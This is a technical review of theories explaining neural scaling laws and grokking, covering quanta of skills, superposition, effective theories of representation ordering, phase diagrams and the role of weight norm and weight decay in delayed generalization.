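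Pythia's exponent of 0.083 describes how the whole loss falls, but the theory is about the reducible part. First subtracting a constant for the unpredictability of text gives larger exponents, such as Chinchilla's 0.34. If α is 0.34, ten times as many quanta would cut the reducible loss by about 54 per cent instead of 17, and group sizes in the clustering experiment should fall with an exponent of −1.34. The measured −1.24 is equally compatible with both values of α, so the experiment does not show which is right.

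*Physics of Skill Learning* also contains a more detailed Geometry model, in which every skill is a direction in the space of the network's weights. With more skills than weights, the directions overlap, and learning one skill can help or harm another. For 1,000 skills with frequencies proportional to 1/*k*, the parameter exponent was about 0.34, the same as Chinchilla's. The quantization and Domino models predict an exponent of zero for these frequencies. Word frequencies roughly follow this law, but skill frequencies may not, and the match with Chinchilla could be a coincidence.

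### Larger models with less interference

A larger model may improve by better separating the features it already represents, even if it learns no new skills. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses this idea to explain scaling laws. In superposition, a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so their directions have to overlap.

Their toy network compresses a long list of features, most of them zero, into *m* numbers and then tries to restore the list. Each feature has its own vector of *m* weights. With strong weight decay, the network keeps vectors mainly for the most common features, and its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features it drops. The quantization model has the same sum, so the exponent is again α. With weak weight decay, or with a rule that makes short vectors grow, all features get a vector,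 and the loss comes from overlaps between the vectors.

If the vectors point in random directions, the squares of these overlaps average 1/*m*. To see why, take a vector **v** of length 1, choose another, **w**, at random, and turn the axes so that **v** is (1, 0, …, 0). The overlap **v** · **w** is then the first coordinate of **w**. The squares of the *m* coordinates of **w** add up to 1, and each has the same average, so that average is 1/*m*. A network twice as wide should therefore have half the reducible loss, largely regardless of how common each feature is. In the toy experiments this held unless the frequencies fell very steeply. For α above 0.5, the exponent was about 2α.

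Liu, Liu and Gore checked the prediction on four families of open language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In the output layer, the vectors for different tokens had average squared overlaps of roughly 1/*m*. The loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Chinchilla's exponent for parameter count corresponds to a width exponent of 0.88.

Both exponents are close to 1, but the toy network has no transformer layers. Wider language models are usually deeper too, so the researchers must assume that the loss due to limited depth falls in a similar way. They also treat each token as one feature. They did not study how the loss depends on data or training steps, which is where the quantization and Domino models differ.

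Superposition is compatible with discrete learning, since a network could acquire a skill suddenly and still perform it more accurately if it were wider. But it differs from the quantization model on what a larger model gains. In *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), Yizhou Liu and Gore argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents, and that changes in the data or architecture affect only the coefficient in front of the power law. In the quantization model, the exponent comes from the data. A direct test would be to change how often different skills occur in a training corpus. This should change the slope of the loss curve if the quantization model is right, but only its height if Liu and Gore are right.

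Another alternative is to model training as a walk on a graph whose nodes are whole algorithms, rather than as the addition of one skill after another. *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023) takes this approach and derives scaling laws from the statistics of such walks.

### Skills that depend on other skills

The quantization model treats quanta as independent, which Michaud and colleagues name as a limitation. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) makes the same criticism. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) changed the parity tasks to test what happens when one skill builds on others. Networks had to compute the parity of four bits in each of four basic tasks, and of all 16 bits in a composite task. The five tasks were equally common, so frequency could not explain why the networks learned the basic tasks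 first.

When the training data included the basic tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, compared with none of the 40 trained on the composite task alone. A network that already computes the four smaller parities only has to combine four values, which is much easier than finding 16 relevant bits at once. Networks with two hidden layers also learned the composite task much faster than networks with one. The researchers warn that the task is contrived and that narrow training works well in many real domains.

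Their practical question was whether they could cut a small, specialised model out of a general one. This would be simple if each skill had its own neurons. They trained networks on two unrelated composite tasks, removed the neurons that mattered least for one of them, and retrained briefly on that task. The network could often still partly do the other task, though this varied with the random starting point. An extra round of training with a penalty on whole groups of weights removed the unwanted skill.

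They then reduced Llama-3.2-1B to a model of Python code. Removing components and retraining took less data than training a small model from scratch or having it imitate a larger one. But after retraining, it made little difference whether they had removed the components that seemed least important for Python or a random selection.

This is a problem for the original proposal, which defines a quantum as an indivisible computational module and suggests that understanding a network would reduce to listing its quanta. A network may acquire a skill all at once but spread it over neurons that also serve other skills, in which case a list of skills would not divide the network into parts. However, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark used a simple removal method, and a better one might separate the skills more cleanly.

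*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) adds dependence between quanta to the theory. The time needed to learn a quantum is now proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, where difficulty depends on what the network can already do. For example, computing *x*⁸ directly is hard, but a network that can already square a number can compute it by squaring three times.

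In one experiment, each of 32 tasks combined its own parity with a parity shared by all the tasks, and the answer was 0 only if both were 1. On one task the loss fell to about half a bit, stayed there, and later fell to nearly zero. A network that has learned only the task's own parity should have a loss of exactly half a bit. Half the time that parity is 0, so the answer is certain and the loss is zero. Otherwise the answer depends on the unknown shared parity and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the loss is one bit.

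The same tasks can also lead to different quanta, depending on the mix of training data. When Minniti and colleagues made dependent tasks five times as common as the simpler tasks they build on, the network learned most of the dependent tasks first, apparently without going through the simpler ones.

### Learning times of single tokens

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, measured the loss on single tokens on a much larger scale. They carried out more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. To each token's loss at training step *t* they fitted an S-shaped curve,

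loss ≈ final loss + Δ / (1 + e^(λ(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *t*₀ is the time at which the model learns the token, Δ is the size of the drop, and λ is its steepness.

In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the times at which tokens were learned roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early in training and ever fewer later. When the researchers shifted each token's loss curve so that the learning times coincided, the drops had much the same shape. That shape and the distribution of learning times were enough to reconstruct how fast the total loss fell. In the examples they show, the loss on a given token dropped at about the same time in three separate runs, so these drops are unlikely to be noise. When they gave more weight to training texts with many tokens that the model learns during a chosen stretch of training, the validation loss fell 11 per cent faster.

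This is the best evidence so far that differences in learning time produce the power law in real language models, but it is weaker evidence for quanta. The fit assigns a learning time to every token, even one whose loss declines slowly, because a small λ turns the drop into a gentle slope. Wang and colleagues use the curve to locate the main drop and do not claim that learning follows it exactly. Ten tokens with the same learning time could also depend on one skill or on ten. Minniti and colleagues make a related point about whole tasks, where a single jump may come from one computation or several partial ones.

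### Telling discrete skills from gradual learning

A better measurement would be to train many models of the same size from different random starting points and compare their losses on the same token. Suppose the loss is 4 bits in small models, nearly zero in large ones, and 2 bits on average at some size in between. If each model either has the skill needed to predict the token or lacks it, about half of the runs at that size should have a loss near 4 bits and the other half a loss near zero. If learning is gradual, most runs should be near 2 bits. Only the spread across runs can distinguish these cases. If larger models improve mainly by reducing interference, the loss should fall a little in every run as the width increases.

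Tokens that depend on several quanta would make the result harder to interpret. If a token depended on two equally valuable quanta, its losses would cluster near 4, 2 and zero, and with many quanta they would look continuous. Researchers should therefore start with tokens that show a single steep drop and seem to need the same skill, such as continuing a numbered list. If these tokens share a quantum, a run that has learned to predict one of them should also have learned to predict the others, even in unrelated texts. Disabling the mechanism behind that quantum should then raise the loss on all of them and leave other predictions mostly intact, although this test will be difficult if the same neurons are used for many skills.

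## Grokking explained by the ordering of representations

The parity networks learned each task suddenly, after a long period of little visible progress. Members of Tegmark's group had studied a similar delay in grokking in 2022. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu and colleagues propose that a network generalizes once the vectors it has learned for its inputs are arranged in an order that fits the task.

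### Parallelograms in a toy model

The toy model learns ordinary addition, without wrapping around. Each number *k* from 0 to 9 has a trainable vector **E**ₖ, which starts at random. To compute *i* + *j*, the model adds **E**ᵢ and **E**ⱼ and passes the result to a decoder, an MLP that outputs the answer. The model has to learn only where to put the vectors and how to decode their sums.

Suppose the training set contains 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The decoder must answer 5 to both **E**₁ + **E**₄ and **E**₂ + **E**₃. If it gives different outputs for different inputs, it can do so only when

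**E**₁ + **E**₄ = **E**₂ + **E**₃.

The four vectors are then the corners of a parallelogram, which may be flattened into a line. Now suppose that 0 + 5 is not in the training set, but other training pairs have moved the vectors so that **E**₀ + **E**₅ also equals this sum. The decoder then receives an input that it already maps to 5, so it answers correctly even though it was never trained on that pair.

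Liu and colleagues measured this order with a representation quality index, the share of all possible parallelograms that the vectors form, within a small tolerance. Evenly spaced vectors, **E**ₖ = **a** + *k***b**, have an index of 1, and random ones almost always have an index of 0. They also predicted accuracy from the vectors alone, counting a held-out pair as correct if its vector sum matched that of a training pair with the same answer. For one-dimensional vectors, the predictions agreed well with the networks' actual accuracy.

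### The effective loss and its slowest mode

The real training loss depends on every weight in the decoder. Liu and colleagues replace it with an effective loss that depends only on the number vectors:

ℓ = average of ‖**E**ᵢ + **E**ⱼ − **E**ₘ − **E**ₙ‖² / (‖**E**₀‖² + ‖**E**₁‖² + …).

The average covers all parallelograms that the training set implies, meaning two training pairs with *i* + *j* = *m* + *n*. The denominator, *Z*, ensures that shrinking all the vectors does not lower the loss. If the list *R* contains the vectors' positions along one dimension, gradient descent gives

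d*R*/d*t* = −*HR*, and so *R*(*t*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ e^(−λᵢ*t*).

Here *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the numerator, divided by *Z*. The *v*ᵢ are its eigenvectors, the λᵢ its eigenvalues in increasing order, and the *a*ᵢ the amounts of each eigenvector present at the start. (The full gradient has another term that keeps *Z* constant. It rescales all components equally, so it does not change their proportions.)

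The first two eigenvalues are always zero, because shifting all the vectors together or stretching their spacing breaks no parallelogram. The other components must decay before the vectors are evenly spaced. The slowest has eigenvalue λ₃ and shrinks by a factor of e, to about 37 per cent, in 1/(λ₃η) steps, where η is the vectors' learning rate. Liu and colleagues found that ordering took about three times as long, when about 5 per cent of that component is left.

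A model of only four numbers, 0 to 3, shows how the training set affects the wait. It has three parallelogram conditions:

**E**₀ + **E**₂ = 2**E**₁, **E**₁ + **E**₃ = 2**E**₂ and **E**₀ + **E**₃ = **E**₁ + **E**₂.

Any departure from even spacing is a mixture of two patterns, (1, −1, −1, 1) and (−1, 3, −3, 1). If the training set contains all ten pairs and *Z* is 1, these patterns decay at rates of 4 and 6.7. With η = 0.001, the slower one shrinks by a factor of e in 250 steps.

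If the researcher leaves out 0 + 3, the network should still get it right eventually, because the first two conditions add up to the third. But the rates become 2 and 10, and the slower pattern needs 500 steps, twice as many as before. If the researcher leaves out 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 instead, only the third condition remains. The pattern (−1, 3, −3, 1) already satisfies it, so λ₃ is zero and training does not correct this irregularity.

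### How much data fixes the order

Ten numbers form 55 pairs, counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one. Liu and colleagues calculated how likely a random training set is to imply even spacing. The probability rises steeply when the set contains about 22 of the pairs, or 40 per cent. In real networks, the number of training steps needed to reach a quality index of 0.95 changed sharply at about the same fraction.

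This is the theory's best result, because the prediction follows from linear algebra and has no adjustable constant. Networks needed fewer steps when they had more data, as predicted, but the step counts matched the theory only in their general trend. Trained networks also usually formed fewer parallelograms than their training sets implied.

The 40 per cent figure is specific to this task. With six numbers, seven well-chosen pairs out of 21 are enough (the paper counts one pair twice and gives eight). For permutations of three objects, the threshold was about 50 per cent. There the model multiplies matrices instead of adding vectors, and deriving a new parallelogram takes three known ones, compared with two for addition. The networks were also more accurate than their parallelograms could account for, so they must have had another way to generalize.

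Liu and colleagues consider their threshold consistent with the results of Power and colleagues, but the percentages are not directly comparable. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), for example, trains networks on 20 per cent of the 9,409 sums modulo 97, counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 separately. If order is ignored, a random sample of that size covers about 36 per cent of the pairs.

### Four phases of learning

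The effective theory estimates how long ordering takes, but it leaves out memorization, so it cannot predict the delay between the two. To study the delay, Liu and colleagues trained networks with many combinations of settings, for up to 100,000 steps each, and sorted the results into four phases.

| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% | Validation accuracy above 90% | Delay between them |
|---|---|---|---|
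| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

Validation accuracy is the accuracy on held-out pairs. The limits are conventions, but they affect how runs are classified. The best-known run of Power and colleagues, which generalized only after 100,000 steps, would count as memorization under these limits.

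One phase diagram plots the learning rate of the number vectors against that of the decoder, both from 0.00001 to 0.01. When the decoder learns quickly and the vectors slowly, the network memorizes, because the decoder learns the right answers for a disordered arrangement before the vectors have moved much. When the decoder learns very slowly and the vectors quickly, the network generalizes, but late. Comprehension requires the vectors to learn faster than the decoder, but not by too much.

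The axes of the other main diagrams are the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. All four phases appear for both addition and permutations, with grokking between comprehension and memorization. If the decoder learns fast, weak weight decay leads to memorization and strong weight decay to confusion. In further diagrams, smaller training batches and a wider initial spread of the vectors both made learning worse.

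The diagrams show all four outcomes for the same task and amount of data, so late generalization depends on the settings, and the task does not make it unavoidable. A single training curve could not show this. The diagrams also show which settings to change to remove the delay. Liu and colleagues conclude that grokking seems to result from poor tuning.

Later studies used the same phases but found different boundaries between them. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) applied slightly different criteria to computing *x* to the power of *y* modulo *m*. As *m* rose from 97 to 1,997, memorization disappeared from the phase diagram and comprehension took up more of it. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), networks grokked the same four operations at all six learning rates and never grokked the other two.

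The comparison with water would be more convincing if a theory could predict a phase boundary. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) derives the boundary between memorization and grokking for an MLP. It predicts that when weight decay increases tenfold, the learning rate at the boundary falls by a factor of about 8. In the experiments, it fell by a factor of about 15. With one overall constant fitted to the measurements, the theory predicts the direction of the change correctly but the slope only roughly.

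### From the toy model to transformers

Liu and colleagues then trained a transformer decoder on addition modulo 53, representing each number as a 256-dimensional vector. When they trained the vectors and the decoder with the same settings, the network grokked. Adding weight decay only to the decoder made the network generalize much sooner, although weight decay had not helped in the toy model. They suspect the larger number of dimensions explains the difference. With dropout, which switches off random parts of the decoder during training, the network generalized in under 1,000 steps and no longer grokked.

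When the transformer generalized, its number vectors formed a circle in their two leading principal components. That looks like the ordering in the toy model, but a circle cannot satisfy the parallelogram conditions. On a clock face, *i* + *j* always has the same answer as (*i* + 1) + (*j* − 1), so the conditions would require

**E**ᵢ₊₁ − **E**ᵢ = **E**ⱼ − **E**ⱼ₋₁

for all *i* and *j*. Every step from one number to the next would be the same vector **d**. Twelve steps lead back to the start, so 12**d** = 0, and all twelve numbers would have the same vector.

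A network that adds on a circle therefore needs a decoder that gives the same answer for different vector sums, as the pizza algorithm does for all the points in one slice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest measuring the distance between two points by how differently the decoder treats them, but they did not develop that version of the theory. Their equations and the 40 per cent threshold apply to ordinary addition, and they offer only an analogy for modular addition.

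The quality index is also unreliable when the vectors have many dimensions. If they are evenly spaced along one dimension and random along the other 255, the index is close to zero, yet a decoder that uses only the first dimension can still produce every correct answer. *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra* (2026) uses a different score for other kinds of arithmetic, including complex numbers built from the integers modulo 7. The score stayed low until the network grokked and then rose sharply. When training data was scarce, higher scores went with higher test accuracy.

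Theory also suggests that representations have to change. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that networks in the kernel regime, where training hardly alters the features they compute, must train on a fixed share of the table to learn modular addition, however large the table is. Networks that leave this regime can generalize far better. This supports the importance of learned representations, though not of parallelograms in particular.

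### When the decoder learns too

The effective theory assumes that the decoder fits the training data perfectly, distinguishes any two inputs and changes infinitely slowly. Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, drop the last assumption. They consider two inputs that should have the same answer. In one dimension, let *r* be half the distance between the inputs and *a* the factor by which the decoder multiplies that distance. Then

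d*a*/d*t* = −2η_dec *r*²*a* and d*r*/d*t* = −η_vec *a*²*r*,

where η_dec and η_vec are the learning rates of the decoder and the vectors. Training can reduce the error either by bringing the inputs together or by making the decoder ignore the difference between them. During training the quantity

*C* = *a*²/(2η_dec) − *r*²/η_vec

stays constant. If it is positive, *r* falls to zero and the inputs merge, which the paper identifies with generalization. If it is negative, *a* falls to zero while the inputs are still apart, which the paper identifies with memorization. If *a* and *r* both start at 1, the inputs merge only when the vectors learn more than twice as fast as the decoder.

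In this formula only the ratio of the learning rates matters, so raising both tenfold should change nothing. But Baek and colleagues summarise their experiments with a limit of about 10⁻⁷ on the product of the rates. On logarithmic axes, a fixed ratio gives a rising line, while a fixed product gives a falling one. The experiments, as described in the paper, therefore do not confirm the formula.

The evidence for a broader claim is better. Baek and colleagues trained networks on relations among 30 items, such as whether two numbers are equal modulo 3. Test accuracy was highest for decoders of intermediate depth. Shallower decoders could not decode the vectors, and deeper ones memorised the training examples without needing the vectors to be arranged in an orderly way.

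### The circuit forms before accuracy jumps

In August 2022, Nanda and Lieberum published a first account of what happens inside a grokking transformer, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. The full version, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* by Nanda, Chan and colleagues, followed in January 2023. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 113 and found that it used the clock algorithm on five circles.

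They then went back through the training run and took two measurements based on these circles. One kept only the circles' contribution to the output, to see how well the new mechanism worked by itself. The other removed that contribution and measured the loss on the training set, to see how much the network still relied on memorised answers.

For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised answers without using the circles. The clock mechanism formed between then and about pass 9,400, while the test loss stayed flat. Over the next 4,600 passes, the network lost the memorised solution, and test accuracy jumped only then. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also describes grokking as the gradual growth of one mechanism followed by the removal of another.

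This fits Liu and colleagues' main idea that useful structure forms gradually and makes generalization possible. But they saw the circle appear at the moment of generalization, whereas Nanda and colleagues found the mechanism in place well before. One possible reason is that the remains of memorization can dominate the leading principal components and hide a smaller circle. When Liu and colleagues looked along the axes that mattered at the end of training, they also found that the vectors had some of the final structure before training began.

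One advantage of the effective theory over the circuit account is that a researcher can calculate λ₃ from the training set before training begins. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to define their measurements and had no general way to predict when the jump would come. So far, though, this advantage is limited to the toy model.

### Measurements taken too early

Liu and colleagues also tracked the effective dimension of the transformer's number vectors, which is roughly the number of directions they spread over. Vectors that vary equally along two directions and no others have an effective dimension of 2. Over 100 runs, the effective dimension rose until the network generalized and then fell steeply. They considered this consistent with the network generalizing when it learns a low-dimensional structure.

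In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) measured how long the fall takes. Truong trained MLPs on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, fixing the overall size of the weights at a different value in each set of runs. In the addition networks that generalized fastest, effective rank, calculated in the same way as effective dimension, was about 50 when test accuracy reached 90 per cent and about 7 at the end. Across settings, the rank at 90 per cent accuracy was typically three to five times the final rank. The fall was not nearly complete until about 18,000 steps after generalization, which is roughly as long as the network had taken to generalize.

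Measuring the rank too early can also hide differences in the complexity of networks' representations. Two networks with neighbouring weight sizes had ranks of 46 and 48 at the moment of grokking, but 42 and 12 at the end of training. The network that ended at 42 never quite reached perfect test accuracy.

In transformers, the early value was only 1.3 to 1.5 times the final one. The timing of the fall also depends on the architecture. In a smaller experiment, a transformer had completed 87 per cent of the fall by the time it grokked, but only 25 per cent when Truong added layer normalization. That comparison used few runs, and the study is a single-author preprint. Its main observation is still plausible, because Liu and colleagues' curve also falls after generalization.

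Truong's results count against the idea that a network must compress its vectors into a few dimensions before it can generalize. A network can answer 90 per cent of new questions correctly while its vectors still spread over about 50 directions. An ordered part of the vectors may already produce the correct answers while the rest remains. Truong cites a measure of how well the parts of the clock mechanism are synchronised, which reached its later level about 1,700 steps before grokking, whereas effective rank settled long after grokking. The results do not contradict the toy model, and Truong did not test the quality index.

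Even late in training, effective dimension can be hard to interpret. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026), two kinds of network started with an effective dimension near 72, and after 50,000 passes through the data one averaged 22.9 and the other 80.2. The networks differed in several ways, so the paper treats these figures as descriptive only. A better test of the ordering theory would track an index that counts only the directions the decoder uses. Liu and colleagues proposed developing an index that takes the decoder into account, but their own index treats all directions alike.

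## Does weight norm cause the delay in grokking?

The ordering theory describes how a network's vectors must be arranged before it can generalize. Its phase diagrams also show that weight decay affects how long this takes. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues attribute the delay to the overall size of the weights. A network with large weights can fit its training data almost at once, but it generalizes only after weight decay has shrunk them.

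### Training loss as an L, test loss as a U

To isolate the effect of weight norm, Liu and colleagues hold it at a chosen value while training a network. After every step they rescale all the weights by a common factor, so training can change the direction of the weight vector but not its length. They repeat this for many norms, each expressed as a multiple α of the network's usual initial norm, to get curves of training loss and test loss against α.

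Their first test used two small networks of the same design. The teacher had fixed random weights and supplied the correct outputs for 100 training and 100 test examples, and the student learned from the training examples. As α increased, the student's training loss fell until α reached 1 and then stayed near zero, forming an L-shaped curve. The test loss also fell until α was about 1 but then rose, forming a U. The student could not reproduce the teacher's function with small weights, while with large weights it could fit the 100 training examples in many ways, most of which gave wrong outputs for other inputs.

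To the right of the U's lowest point, the training loss is almost flat, so only weight decay moves the weights much. If η is the learning rate and γ the weight decay, each step multiplies the norm by 1 − ηγ. A network that starts at norm *w*₀ therefore reaches the lowest point, at *w*_c, after about

*t* ≈ ln(*w*₀/*w*_c) / (ηγ)

steps. With η = 0.001 and γ = 1, a network that starts at twice the best norm needs about 690 steps. With γ = 0.1 it needs 6,900, and without weight decay it never arrives.

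The student behaved this way. Starting from α = 2, it did not generalize without weight decay, generalized late with γ = 0.03, and did so much sooner with γ = 1. The time it took to fit the training data did not depend on γ. Starting from α = 0.5, it generalized quickly at every setting.

### Grokking on images, reviews and molecules

If the explanation is general, enlarging the initial weights should produce grokking on tasks where it does not normally occur. Liu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplied the initial weights by a constant (9 in one set of runs). The network soon fitted the 1,000 images, but its test accuracy rose much later. For weight decay γ between about 0.1 and 1, the delay was inversely proportional to γ, as the formula predicts. With weaker decay, the network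 generalized sooner than predicted, so something besides weight decay was probably helping it generalize.

They then trained a recurrent network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With 1,000 reviews and initial weights six times the usual size, it fitted the training set within 100 steps and began to generalize after about 1,000 steps, though without a sharp jump. With all the training reviews, training and test loss were both U-shaped as functions of weight norm, and the gap that had let large weights delay generalization was gone.

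The third task was to predict a property of small molecules. With 200 training molecules, initial weights three times the usual size, and no weight decay, the test loss dropped sharply after about 10,000 steps. Liu and colleagues infer that training must contain some implicit regularization, a tendency towards simpler solutions that nobody added on purpose.

These experiments show that delayed generalization can happen outside arithmetic. However, they needed small training sets and unusually large weights, and the researchers concede that the set-up is somewhat artificial.

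### Why arithmetic groks with ordinary weights

Modular addition groks even when the weights start at their usual size. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the vectors that represent the numbers, which start out disordered. With random vectors, the decoder has to memorise roughly *p*² separate pairs for a modulus *p*, which takes large weights. Once the vectors are ordered, it has to distinguish only about *p* sums, which takes much smaller weights. A norm that suits memorising is therefore too large for the ordered solution. With MNIST, the raw pixels are already a good representation, so the test loss hardly depends on learning a better one.

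A transformer trained on addition modulo 113 fit this account. Its weight norm rose while it memorized, peaked during the delay before generalization, and fell below its starting value as the network generalized. Liu and colleagues then shrank the initial weights to 0.8 of their usual size and held the norm constant throughout training. Training and test accuracy rose almost together, so the grokking nearly disappeared.

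This is the paper's most direct intervention, but it doesn't establish what kind of cause the norm is. A falling norm might be necessary for late generalization, or reaching the right norm might be sufficient for it. A weaker possibility is that the norm only determines the length of the delay when weight decay is on.

### Late generalization under a rising norm

Weight decay is not necessary for grokking. Neither the best-known run of Power and colleagues nor the molecule experiment in *Omnigrok* used it. The norm may still have fallen for another reason in those runs, but Golechha reported in 2024 that networks can grok without weight decay while their norm increases. He found this on MNIST and film reviews, two of the datasets used in *Omnigrok*. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) cites this result among several challenges to the norm explanation.

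In their workshop paper *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) also found rising norms. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition and subtraction modulo 113 until it grokked. They then trained a second transformer modulo 107 by distillation, meaning that it learned from both the correct answers and the first transformer's output probabilities. The second transformer generalized from only 20 per cent of the table, even without weight decay. Without the first transformer's outputs, it failed to generalize from that much data, with or without weight decay.

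However, the teacher steers the second network towards the general solution in a way that ordinary training does not. Networks trained without a teacher on 30 per cent of the table grokked with weight decay, but did not grok without it within 15,000 iterations. Singh and colleagues conclude that their experiments rule out weight decay and falling norms as primary explanations. The results do show that a network can generalize without a falling norm, but they provide much less evidence about what ends the delay when there is no teacher.

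A model simple enough to solve on paper gives a cleaner counterexample. In the preprint by Gning and Dohmatob (2026), *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, every example has a label of +1 or −1, a signal equal to the label times a small number ε, and hundreds of random features that carry no information. The model's output is

*uv* × signal + **w** · noise,

where *u*, *v* and **w** are trainable. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, the model can quickly fit nearly all the training labels through chance correlations with the noise. The signal's contribution, θ = ε*uv*, grows on a timescale proportional to 1/ε, so for a weak signal the test accuracy stays low long after the training accuracy is high. This happens even when weight decay is zero.

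The equations also imply that the norm can rise throughout. If *u* and *v* start small, memorizing gives the noise weights a length of about 3. With ε = 0.01, a full contribution of θ = 1 requires *u* = *v* = 10, which brings the total norm to about 14. The generalizing solution has larger weights, and the model still reaches it late. Grokking therefore does not always require a falling norm, although this model is far simpler than a transformer.

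### From lazy to rich learning

Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2024 that grokking is a transition from lazy to rich learning. A network first fits its training data in the lazy (or kernel) regime, where its features hardly change, and learns better features only later. Gning and Dohmatob see a similar separation in their model, which fits the noise quickly while the signal grows slowly. If grokking is such a transition, a falling norm is at most one way to leave the lazy regime.

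*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* describes how weight decay can drive the transition. It considers networks trained on squared error with a penalty on large weights. The penalty keeps the outputs slightly short of their targets, so some error remains even when every training answer is correct. For a network with one hidden layer, the share of a pattern that remains as error is

2γ / (Λ + 2γ),

where γ is the suitably scaled weight decay and Λ measures how readily the network's current features can produce that pattern. If γ is 0.01, a pattern with Λ = 0.98 has 2 per cent of its target missing, while one with Λ = 0.02 has half missing. The remaining error is thus largest, in relative terms, where the features are poorest, and it keeps pushing the network to improve them.

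Besides shrinking the weights, weight decay therefore maintains an error signal after the network has fitted its training data. The theory derives this effect under simplifying assumptions and does not require the weight norm to pass any particular value.

### Why the right norm is not enough

The experiments in *Omnigrok* show that even with a suitable weight norm, a network needs enough training data to generalize. Liu and colleagues varied the size of the training set and found a minimum below which no norm produced generalization. For a transformer trained on modular addition, that minimum was about a quarter of the addition table.

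Networks with the same norm can also generalize at different speeds. According to Truong and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues found that a sparse subnetwork, which uses only some of the weights, generalized faster than a dense network of equal norm. The speed must therefore depend on where the weights are and what they compute, as well as on their total size.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether weight norm causes the delay in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. In their one-layer transformers, the internal vectors usually became concentrated in fewer directions shortly before the network generalized. They prevented this by mixing the vectors during training, which delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps on average. When they also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of the undisturbed runs, the delay was about 8,300 steps, and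 28 of 30 runs eventually grokked.

They conclude that the concentration of the vectors, not the norm, is the main cause of the delay. The experiment supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that a normal norm does not guarantee a normal delay, but mixing representations interferes directly with what the network is learning, so we would expect some delay anyway. The experiment does not test the effect of changing the norm while leaving the representations alone. The paper is a preprint by largely the same team as *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, which argues that the norm is important.

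Lowering the norm too aggressively also does harm. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the signal's final contribution with weight decay γ is about

θ = 1 − γ/(ε*q*),

or zero if this is negative. Here *q* is the share of the labels' variance that the noise features cannot fit, about 0.1 in the example above. To get 95 per cent of test examples right, θ must reach about 0.83. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.0001 it reaches 0.9, which is enough. With γ = 0.0005 it stops at 0.5, for a test accuracy of only about 63 per cent, and with γ = 0.001 the model does not learn the signal at all.

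In the single-author preprint *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) fine-tuned a language model with fewer than 12,000 parameters on small modular sums. As weight decay increased, the share of runs that passed 70 per cent accuracy on held-out sums rose from 20 to 90 per cent and then fell to zero, which agrees with *Omnigrok*'s U-shaped curve. However, Ootani measures whether networks generalize at all, and in the runs he plots, the networks memorized the training data only slightly before they generalized.

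### Smaller weights or larger relative steps

A training step changes a network's behaviour more when its weights are small. For Adam-type optimizers, the effective learning rate is roughly the learning rate divided by the weight norm, so halving the norm has about the same effect as doubling the learning rate. This equivalence is exact only for networks whose outputs do not change when all their weights are scaled together. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar et al., 2025) argues that the ratio of learning rate to weight norm, not the norm alone, is responsible for grokking.

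They trained a one-layer transformer on a fifth of the sums modulo 117 for a million steps, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They let the weight norm change freely in one set of runs and periodically rescaled the weights to keep it roughly constant in the other. The networks with a constant norm generalized quickly and consistently across random starting points, while those with a free norm needed strong weight decay to do so.

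The usual order of events fits this explanation. While a network memorises, its norm grows and its steps become smaller relative to its weights. Weight decay then lowers the norm, and the relative step size increases again. Holding the norm at 0.8 of its usual starting value, as in *Omnigrok*, would prevent the slowdown from the start, so that experiment cannot distinguish a direct effect of the norm from an effect of relative step size.

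Lyle and colleagues have better evidence from changing the learning rate while controlling the norm. They trained networks at a rate too low for grokking, in some cases for several hundred thousand steps, and then raised it. Raising it to 0.01 made the networks generalize soon afterwards, but raising it to 0.001 did not. The larger increase ended the delay without a long decline in the norm.

Large relative steps were not always sufficient either. When the researchers added layer normalization, networks with a constant norm failed to generalize. Rescaling the activations made the inputs to attention too large, and the network could not reduce them because its norms were fixed. Adding weight decay to the scale parameters of the normalization layers solved the problem.

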